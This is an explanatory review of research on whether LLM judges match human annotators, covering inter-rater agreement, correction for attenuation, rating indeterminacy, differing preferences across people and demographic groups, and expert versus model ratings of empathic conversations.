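Models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with one another, and the same was true of individual texts. The researchers set aside one coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the higher-agreement tasks, the models matched the coder who was set aside on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they split. On the lower-agreement tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

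With yes-or-no labels, when two coders disagree, the third must side with one of them. The 66% is therefore how often the models sided with the majority in a two-to-one split, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Going by the agreement rates that Nakamura and colleagues report, when two coders agreed, the third gave the same label about 92% of the time on the higher-agreement tasks and 81% on the lower-agreement ones. The models predicted the third coder's label nearly as well, at 89% and 81%.

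Models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided people. On the higher-agreement tasks, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels differed was 0.075 when the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. Five political scientists, each an expert on one of two topics in the study, also labelled 20 texts apiece. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but 60% on those that divided the models most.

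Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models have trouble with the same ambiguous texts. In one example, a member of parliament warmly praises a colleague's campaign for local maternity care. The codebook doesn't settle whether that is emotive rhetoric or ordinary courtesy, so either label is defensible. So when a judge's label differs from a human's, the model hasn't necessarily made an error. They also say that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to capable models.

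If unclear rules cause the disagreement, clearer ones should reduce it. The researchers tested this on a task in which coders read advice given to US leaders during Cold War crises and decide whether each text is mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. They added sharper definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

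Some of the human gain may come from practice, because the same three people labelled the same texts again and one of them had written the new codebook. The crowd workers provide a check on this because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new codebook. The chance that two workers' labels differed was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

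Gains this large are probably unusual. When the researchers tried 64 versions of the prompt on each task, the most helpful addition was explicit classification rules, which raised agreement with the human labels by only about 3 percentage points.

### How demanding was the test?

The human benchmark was fairly easy for the models to reach. Nakamura and colleagues coded the texts themselves, without training or a pilot round. They acknowledge that a professional coding team, which would have had both, would probably agree more. They partly address this with three further datasets that come with detailed codebooks and the original researchers' labels. On sentences from British party manifestos, the six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.44 with them. On nostalgia in European manifestos, the original coders had an alpha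 of 0.56 with one another, and GPT-5.5 had 0.54 with them. So the models also matched coding teams that Nakamura and colleagues had no part in choosing, although the coders in these teams agreed only moderately with one another.

Rare labels are also a problem for splitting the tasks into halves by alpha. In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had alphas below 0.45. For example, they agreed on 90% of diplomats' interviews about commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37, but on only 72% of texts about gun control, with an alpha of 0.41. The gun control task is therefore in the higher-agreement half and the interviews are in the lower-agreement half. With 100 texts per task, one changed label can also move alpha considerably. The results for individual texts are more convincing than the split because they use plain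 agreement and compare texts within the same task.

Parity between judges and people is also less trustworthy when people disagree, because low agreement among people makes any judge, even a useless one, look better by comparison. Suppose three people split two to one on a yes-or-no item. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, or 33%. A coin flip agrees with each person half the time, so it seems to do better than the people.

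*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can hide a judge's errors. One of its tests used pairs of sentences. For each pair, five people had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the figures are alphas.

| Items | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
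| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems slightly better than a person, but it falls well short on the items where everybody agreed. Elangovan and colleagues call the overall match an illusion. That is a little strong, because they selected those items for unanimity, which makes the human figure 1.00 by definition. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. Nakamura and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because the coder they score the models against plays no part in sorting the texts. Still, a single overall figure can't show that a judge is as good as a person, so agreement on the items where people agree is worth reporting separately.

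The judge's agreement with people still fell from 0.83 to 0.37 as people's agreement with one another fell, which fits Nakamura and colleagues' account. But even on the items where people's alpha was 0.04, the judge's answers over 20 runs had an alpha of 0.93 with one another. A judge's consistency is therefore a poor sign that people will agree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that the spread of a judge's possible scores was at best weakly correlated with the spread of human ratings, and not correlated at all for verbosity and complexity.

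### When people agree and the judge still fails

An LLM can be a poor judge even when people agree with one another. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to identify features of rituals in 567 passages about 73 cultures. For six features, such as whether people sang or marched in synchrony, two people had coded every passage. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

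Across the six features, human kappa correlated at 0.61 with the models' F1. With so few features, this could easily be due to chance, though ratings of empathy show a similar relation, at 0.67. On the two features where human kappa was below 0.40, the models' average F1 was 0.31. On synchronous singing, where the two people almost always agreed (kappa 0.92), the average was only 0.57 and the best model reached 0.75. F1 and kappa are different scales, so comparisons between them are approximate.

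People tended to err by overlooking behaviour, while most models reported too much of it. The models also agreed with one another much less than the two people did (a kappa of 0.23 compared with 0.57). Ambiguous passages that confuse everyone equally would not easily explain all this.

Im's customer-service conversations are a clearer example, because people mostly agreed with one another but the weaker judge passed nearly everything. A judge can also be more accurate for one community than another, even when people agree equally often in both. Low human agreement limits how well a judge can appear to do, but high agreement doesn't guarantee a good result.

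### How noise caps a judge's score

As with the ratings of deference above, noise in the human ratings limits even a perfect judge's correlation with them to $\sqrt{R_h}$, where $R_h$ is their reliability. The judge's own scores may be noisy too. The standard correction for attenuation, meaning the weakening of a correlation by noise, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

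$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_h \times R_j}}$$

where $R_j$ is the judge's reliability. Suppose a judge's warmth scores have a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings. If the human reliability is 0.40 and the judge's is 0.90, the corrected correlation is

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.90}} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

This judge tracks warmth fairly well, and much of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings. If the human reliability were 0.80 instead, the corrected figure would be only 0.53, and most of the shortfall would come from the judge.

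The formula also shows that "human level" is a lower standard in domains where people agree less. Under the usual assumptions, the correlation between two raters equals the reliability of one rater, $R$. If a perfectly repeatable judge also has a correlation of $R$ with a rater, its corrected correlation is $R/\sqrt{R} = \sqrt{R}$. That is 0.90 if people have a correlation of 0.81 with one another, but only 0.60 if theirs is 0.36. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore distinguishes the level of a typical annotator from the higher ceiling for an ideal model with no rater noise. A judge can exceed human-human agreement, which people often call a ceiling, and still be far from perfect.

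Yes-or-no labels allow a similar correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that one can recover a judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels if one knows how often the people err. The judge's errors must be independent of theirs once the true answer is fixed, and the correction for attenuation also assumes independent errors. But if people and models make mistakes on the same texts, as Nakamura and colleagues find, their errors aren't independent. Some of their agreement then comes from making the same mistakes, and both corrections can make the judge look better than it is.

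A bias that the judge repeats on every run also counts as reliability in the formula, because $R_j$ only measures whether the scores repeat. The corrected figure helps estimate how much of a poor result is noise, but it should appear beside the observed figure, not replace it.

### One colleague or an average of several

A judge can seem to outperform people just because it has an easier target. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges rate 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages, each also rated by three people. These are the correlations for task quality, meaning whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check.

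| Reference | Judges | A person |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Mean of two raters | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Mean of all three raters | 0.519 | – |

A researcher who compared the judges with the average of all three raters, but compared people with one another in pairs, would set 0.519 beside 0.474 and conclude that the judges had surpassed people. In each row with a fair comparison, they are slightly worse. (Mukherjee and colleagues report the middle row as angles, and the correlations are the cosines of those angles.)

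The judges' scores are the same in every row, and only the noise in the reference changes. The mean of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.474$, three raters have a reliability of 0.73. A judge's correlation should therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt{0.73/0.474} \approx 1.24$, from 0.418 to 0.519, which is the figure in the table.

The fair procedure is to hold out one rater, average the others' ratings, and score both the judge and the held-out rater against that average, then repeat this for each rater and average the results. The held-out rater's own rating has to stay out of the average, because otherwise people get credit for agreeing with themselves. The last row has no human figure for this reason.

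Unmatched comparisons are common. In their benchmark of scientific laws, Huang and colleagues compared the judges with labels combined from five experts, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. The judges' high kappas are still good results, but the claim that they match experts is less secure than it looks. Elangovan and colleagues' table has the same problem because its last column uses majority labels. Nakamura and colleagues compared models with individual coders in their main analysis. Using the coders' majority vote instead raised the models' alphas by 0.08 on average, enough to decide whether many judges count as human-level.

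### Do judges reach the human level in subjective domains?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a much more favourable view of LLM judges in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, a study of emotional support by chatbots. They conclude from a review of earlier work that well-prompted judges in subjective domains are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling".

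In some studies, LLM judges agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which extracts details about human annotation from research papers, the best model had 79.9% agreement with people, compared with 79.2% between people. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether chatbots hold their position under challenge. Its judge had kappas of 0.41 to 0.47 with people, compared with 0.40 between people, and the paper attributes most errors to ambiguous labels. But that comparison uses 30 items, so each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. A mediocre judge would also be expected to match people when their agreement is this low.

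Other evidence makes the general claim hard to defend. The review cites the JUDGE-BENCH study, in which GPT-4o agreed with people on the safety of chatbot conversations less than chance would predict. The support study's own judges correlated at only about 0.40 with human ratings of real support conversations, which the study places at or below the human level.

Mukherjee and colleagues' fair comparisons also count against it. For linguistic acceptability, judges had a correlation of 0.207 with individual raters, while people had a correlation of 0.357 with one another. For hallucinations (invented or unsupported content), which the researchers also class as subjective, the correlations were 0.239 and 0.364. The judges reached 58% and 66% of the human level on these two measures, compared with 88% for task quality.

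Noisier human ratings don't explain this gap. If we treat the judges as perfectly repeatable, correcting for attenuation gives correlations of 0.61 for task quality, 0.40 for hallucinations and 0.35 for linguistic acceptability. People agreed with one another somewhat less on the last two criteria, but the judges' agreement with them fell much further.

The strongest evidence for human-level judges comes from tasks where people agree closely and the judge has a reference answer. In Han and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and half of the 54 models still qualified as human-level. Matching people at that level of agreement is much stronger evidence of a good judge than matching them at a kappa of 0.40, but it isn't evidence about subjective domains.

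### Unclear instructions and different values

Whether better instructions will help depends on why people disagree. If the codebook doesn't say whether polite praise counts as emotive rhetoric, an item that contains polite praise has more than one defensible rating. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. Adding a rule about polite praise resolves it for both people and capable models.

Sometimes the instructions are adequate but people need training to apply them. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed emotions, judged people's behaviour or evaluated things. The students had practised in class for a semester, and most were native speakers of German, not English. They did not reach high agreement with one another. The language models agreed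 more with an experienced linguist than with the students. If the researchers had measured only the students' agreement, they might have concluded that the sentences were too ambiguous to label consistently and expected too little of the models.

Some disagreements would remain even with training and a perfect codebook. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares how people describe two chatbot answers with which answer they prefer. When the request was for ideas about leftover bananas, people agreed completely on the answers' attributes but split almost evenly on which answer was better overall. They understood the answers the same way but wanted different things. The LLM majority matched the human majority on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 cases with a majority for overall preference. The researchers had classed most of these cases as contested, so agreement on preference would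 probably be higher on ordinary questions.

A codebook could force agreement here, for example by telling everyone to prefer the shorter answer, but then the ratings would reflect its author's taste. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn that telling coders to mark every unclear text "no" raises agreement but may make the labels less valid. They suggest revising the rules until clearer wording stops helping, then reporting a range. If 30 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 50 clearly negative and 20 remain ambiguous, the share of positive texts is between 30% and 50%.

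When people disagree because their values differ, even a range is incomplete, because it treats the disagreement as uncertainty about a single answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes estimating one true label from matching the distribution of labels people give. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, a judge that always picks the first agrees with the majority every time, but its choices don't show that anyone prefers the second.

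## When people want different things, whose judgment does the judge reproduce?

Two people can understand a pair of answers the same way, follow the same instructions and still choose differently because one prefers brevity and the other detail. Researchers call such differences preference heterogeneity when they are stable across items.

Averages hide these differences. Suppose every item has a short answer and a long one, and 60% of people always prefer the short one. A judge that always picks the short answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree when both prefer the short answer or both prefer the long one:

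$$0.60^2 + 0.40^2 = 0.52$$

The judge beats the human benchmark by eight percentage points, yet it never agrees with the 40% who want the long answer. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal this problem. If the short answer comes first half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so the judge's kappa with a random person is 0.20, while the kappa between two random people is 0.04.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer on every item. A judge that always picks the short answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time. A judge that picks it on a random 60% of items reproduces the human split but agrees with a random person only 52% of the time, so the benchmark gives a higher score to the judge that ignores the minority. Always picking the short answer also exaggerates the difference between systems. If one chatbot writes all the short answers, people prefer it in 60% of comparisons, but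 this judge gives it a win rate of 100%.

You can't tell from the two agreement figures whether each person's tastes are stable. Suppose the judge always picks the short answer. If the same 40% of people always prefer the long answer, the judge never agrees with them and always agrees with everyone else. If each person prefers the short answer on a random 60% of items, the judge agrees with each of them 60% of the time. In both cases, the judge agrees with people 60% of the time overall, and two people agree with each other 52% of the time. To tell these cases apart, you need several ratings from each person and a record of who gave each rating.

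### When one person would accept either answer

A 60/40 split can also arise when most people find both answers acceptable and pick one only because they have to. A judge that always chose the short answer would then disappoint few people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, built a framework for such cases that distinguishes forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, from response sets, in which a rater lists every option that could reasonably apply.

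Suppose people rate whether two comments are toxic. For the first comment, 30% think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, and half of that group says "yes" when forced to choose.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are | Say "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Second comment | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

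A moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove the first comment and keep the second. Both comments get identical forced choices, so collecting more of them wouldn't help tell the comments apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task instructions specify what raters should do when several options fit, for example by offering a "maybe" option for that case.

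Agreement scores are a worse guide to choosing a judge when people and judges settle borderline cases differently. Suppose a judge and people agree on which comments are borderline, but when forced to choose, the judge answers "yes" to those comments and people answer "no". The judge gets a poor agreement score even though it assesses the comments the same way. Another judge may score well by matching people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about which comments are borderline.

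To measure the effect, Guerdan and colleagues gave eight commercial models 11 rating tasks, such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency, and collected both forced choices and response sets from each model. They then selected the best judge by various agreement measures and tested it on two practical jobs, filtering out bad texts and estimating how common a property is. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of the eight on forced-choice agreement. On the fluency of summaries, selecting a judge by a forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports a largest loss of 31%.

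The human data in these experiments are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this rate across the range they had measured in the models. The results therefore show how large the distortion could plausibly be, and real raters might produce less of it. The fluency error is harder to dismiss because it appeared even when the researchers assumed that people never accepted a second option. Forced choice had concealed that the judges did accept one.

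When a task can't include a "maybe" option, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the share of people who accept each option with the share of the judge's runs that accept it. In their simulations, having both forced-choice ratings and response sets (all the options a rater accepts) for about 100 items was almost as good as having response sets for every item.

Response sets would also clarify the 60/40 split. If nearly everybody lists both answers, one judge can serve them all. If people list only the answer they prefer, their preferences conflict, and any verdict goes against some people.

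### Shared perceptions and different priorities

People may want different answers because they notice different things or care about different things. In the example of the leftover bananas, *JudgeProfile* found that people agreed about the answers' attributes but not about which answer was better. Its main experiment tests the same idea on 21 LLM judges, which chose the better response in 50,013 pairs and separately compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

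On the 11,524 pairs that divided the judges most, two judges agreed on the winner 49.8% of the time and on the attributes 84.3% of the time. The first figure is low because the researchers selected pairs on which at least a third of the judges backed the less popular response. If all 21 judges give a verdict on such a pair, only 48% to 53% of judge pairings can agree on the winner. It is fairer to compare how often two judges agree on attributes when they choose the same winner and when they choose different ones. After the researchers excluded two judges that strongly favored one position, the other 19 agreed on attributes 91.9% of the time when they chose the same winner and only slightly less often, 85.9%, when they chose different ones.

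In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All of them found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. The researchers explain such splits with a model in which each judge weighs the attributes differently:

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ records which response has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the judge gives that attribute, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Suppose the first plan is more insightful, so $d_k$ is +1 for insight, and the second is more specific, so $d_k$ is −1 for specificity. With $b = 0$ and weights of 2 for insight and 1 for specificity, the total is 1 and the judge picks the first plan with a probability of 73%. Swapping the weights lowers that to 27%, although the judge's perception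 of the plans hasn't changed.

Each judge's fitted weights were stable, with a split-half reliability above 0.9, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

The explanation fails for some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. When judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, usually at least one of them is wrong, and no choice of weights will settle the disagreement. The high average agreement on attributes is also somewhat inflated, because a comparison counted only if each judge's answer stayed the same when the order of the responses was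 reversed, which removes many close calls.

LLM judges with matching perceptions usually reached the same verdict, but not always. When two judges had each given consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, which is good evidence that priorities matter. The evidence for people is much thinner. Seven raters agreed on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of attributes, but on only 21 cases, which the researchers had picked because models disagreed about them.

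### Can one judge reproduce the spread of ratings?

One could try to represent the minority by running a judge many times and treating its answers as a sample of opinion. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each comment 40 times at various temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is).

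The researchers compared the two sets of labels using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on labels from the same dataset, scored 0.30. The researchers also checked whether the models' labels varied more on the comments where people's labels varied more. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. So few people labeled each comment that the measured variation in their labels is imprecise, and even an ideal model's correlation would be well below 1. But RoBERTa's result shows that the four models missed a pattern that a model can learn.

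The models' labels are a little worse than the paper's title suggests. Even on comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, the four models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. They did best on emotions that people state explicitly. The correlation between the human and model rates was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Three of the models also applied the disapproval label far too often.

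Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 made its answers more random but barely reduced its divergence, from 0.575 to 0.554. Inoshita and colleagues had more success with a correction learned from human labels, which maps how often a model chooses each emotion to how often people do. It reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models, to about 0.5, but increased it for the fourth.

Another option is to train a model to predict disagreement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for stating a confidence close to the share of people who chose its label. If three of five people call a comment offensive, the model should answer "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. They report that this brought its confidence closer to human disagreement on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness without making its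 labels less accurate. The method needs training data with several labels per text, and even an accurate confidence of 0.6 doesn't show who the other 40% are.

### Which groups does a judge resemble?

Datasets that record who each rater is let researchers check a judge against one group at a time. This matters because a judge can pass a well-designed statistical test on the pooled ratings and still fail on one group's ratings. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes several human ratings of each item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the evidence shows that disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

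Given enough items, the judge that always picks the short answer would easily pass the test. With a 60/40 split and three raters per item, replacing one rater with this judge raises average agreement from 52% to 57%. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement, measured by alpha, is below 0.2, which rules out a 60/40 split. But a 75/25 split gives an alpha of about 0.25, and the judge would then pass while ignoring the preferences of a quarter of people.

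The researchers recognise that their test can miss a mismatch with a smaller group, because it picks the rating to replace at random from everyone's ratings and so compares the judge with a typical rater. They suggest running the test separately within each group when each rater's group is known.

A pass or a fail also gives little information about the size of a difference. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured that size for 23 models with downloadable weights. It used 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales, with work emails rated for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave the five ratings with the ratings from each group.

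They had a good reason to compare whole distributions. In one example, four men rated the offensiveness of a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but half of the women saw nothing offensive and one found it very offensive. The researchers' similarity score depends on how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

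$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{distance moved}}{4}$$

The average distance in this example is one point, so the similarity is 0.75, even though the means are identical.

When the models were not told whose view to take, their ratings were most similar to those of White and college-educated raters. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as judges, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters. That difference is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one point on the scale. The gap shrank when each group had the same number of raters per text, but the order of the groups did not change. The average gap between men and women was below 0.01.

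Differences between groups were even smaller in a test on photographs. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models rated the attractiveness of 102 faces that 2,513 people had already rated. A company that sells beauty advice produced the study, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and used public ratings. The models' agreement with people hardly varied with the raters' sex, age or sexual preference. Even across narrow groups defined by combinations of these traits, the average rank correlation with the models' combined ratings ranged only from 0.40 to 0.49, and some of these groups were small.

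People still differ in their taste in faces. The average correlation between two people's rankings was just 0.35, and Grandas and colleagues cite earlier estimates that individual taste accounts for about 40% of the variance in such ratings. Most of that taste evidently doesn't depend on demographics. Except for Grok's, the models' ratings correlated at about 0.75 with the average rating, compared with 0.59 for a typical person's. As with the 60/40 split, a judge can track the consensus better than most people do even when many people disagree with it.

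A small gap between demographic groups is therefore reassuring about those groups, but it is weak evidence that one judge suits everyone. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier findings that a person's past ratings or stated values predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. Their raters also judged only English texts, and differences between countries and language communities may be larger.

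### Telling a judge whose standards to apply

Better instructions might solve this problem. If the judge favors short answers by default, the prompt can tell it to judge as someone who wants detail. Occhipinti and colleagues tested a common version of this idea by telling their models to answer as a member of a particular group, then checking whether the ratings moved closer to that group's.

Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a member of a particular group had close to zero effect on average, but the effect differed between groups. It made the models' answers slightly more similar to those of White raters and men, and less similar to those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. The drop was mostly on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, more than the average gap the instruction was supposed to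 close. For Black women, the drop was 0.087. On politeness, similarity did not drop for any of the minority groups.

The models seem to have applied a stereotype of who takes offense. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters gave offensiveness ratings 0.052 above the overall mean, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women rated only 0.003 above the mean, yet the models' ratings rose by 0.039 when they were told to answer as a woman.

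Success on politeness was partly accidental. The models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did, so almost any increase in their ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 group descriptions moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the mean.

Larger models weren't better at taking a group's view, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size tested, though leading commercial models might be. The models did better before instruction training, when telling them to take a group's view helped on average for every group. This suggests that they have at least some ability to represent different groups.

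A person's own account of their standards ought to work better than a demographic label, which describes those standards only crudely. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, give business proposals the same scores as each of nine experts had given them. The experts came from language-technology research and the IT industry, and had scored the proposals on criteria such as innovativeness and market size.

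With only a description of the criteria, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's 2%. A judge validated against the first expert would have been a poor replacement for the second. Adding a few examples of an expert's scores raised the match rate for all nine experts, from an average of 16% to 27%, and fine-tuning (further training) on each expert's scores raised the average to 33%.

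Written standards were less helpful. Lin and colleagues tried model editing, which makes targeted changes inside a model, and gave it each expert's professional background. When they added the expert's own account of how they scored proposals, the model matched seven of the nine experts less closely, by as much as 13 percentage points. The experts wrote these accounts after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. Each expert had only about 49 test proposals, so the smaller drops mean little. The accounts also went into the editing method, so a stronger model might still be able to follow them in an ordinary prompt.

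Both studies suggest that showing a judge how people rate works better than describing the people. *JudgeProfile* does this efficiently by keeping each judge's comparisons of attributes fixed and using labels from a dataset to learn how much each attribute should count. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset with obvious differences in style, but without it the average gain was still 4 percentage points. With 256 labels per dataset, the method improved agreement by 1.7 to 4.1 points on the four judges used for a direct comparison, more than fine-tuning did with the same labels.

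The researchers also wrote rubrics naming the six most important attributes. Reweighting those attributes worked better than the rubric for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. A rubric can include both brevity and detail, but the judge still decides which should win when they conflict, and the 60% and the 40% disagree about exactly that.

Each dataset in this experiment had one set of labels, some of which came from AI models or benchmark answers. The results therefore show that a judge can adapt to a dataset's standard, but nobody has yet used them to serve two groups with opposing tastes. In principle, one could learn separate weights for people who want short answers and people who want long ones. That would require labels from both groups and a way to tell which group a new user belongs to.

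## Can a judge that reads a conversation stand in for the people who were in it?

Two people may rate the same reply differently because one of them knows something the other doesn't. "Shall I call your sister?" may comfort or upset a person in distress, depending on how they get on with the sister, and the transcript may not mention that. Here, an exchange is intimate to the extent that its meaning depends on a relationship, a shared history or a private feeling that isn't in the transcript. A couple's conversation about shopping that no outsider could follow is therefore more intimate than a stranger's online account of a divorce that includes every relevant fact, even if the subject is less emotional.

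In such domains, a judge has two human standards to meet. The observer standard is the judgment of someone who reads the exchange from outside, often an expert. The participant standard is the judgment of someone who took part, for example about whether they felt understood.

Psychotherapy researchers have long measured the client's and the counsellor's views of their working relationship separately. *CARE* (2026) explains that a common questionnaire has two nearly identical versions, one for each of them. Their answers can differ even though both were in the room. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) cites a finding that therapists tend to underestimate how strong the relationship feels to the patient.

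### Experts and models reading the same conversations

The most detailed evidence on the observer standard comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They studied 200 written conversations in which one speaker shares a personal problem and the other offers support. They took 50 from each of four datasets, each with its own framework for rating empathy. Together the frameworks contain 21 questions, or sub-components, such as whether the supporter gave advice or would have made the other person feel cared for.

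Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered every question that applied to each conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same. The models gave similar ratings, so the main analysis uses only Gemini. The researchers also had ratings from crowd workers, and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size.

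The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another. The experts' kappas with one another correlated at 0.67 with Gemini's kappas, but only at 0.17 with the crowd's. The table shows eight of the questions.

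| What the supporter did | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explored their experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrased to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicated an understanding of their feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
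| Showed empathy, as a single rating | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissed their emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts and Gemini both did well on advice and questions, which a reader can point to in the text. The experts agreed least clearly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues think raters have to guess what the supporter intended and how the other person felt when they answer such questions. Gemini still matched the experts' median rating fairly well there, so it can find the middle view even when experts disagree. It did worst on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, which is worrying if the judge is meant to protect vulnerable users. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, so the exact values are uncertain.

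Crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter says "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed with the experts, but the other three thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged elaboration or showed understanding.

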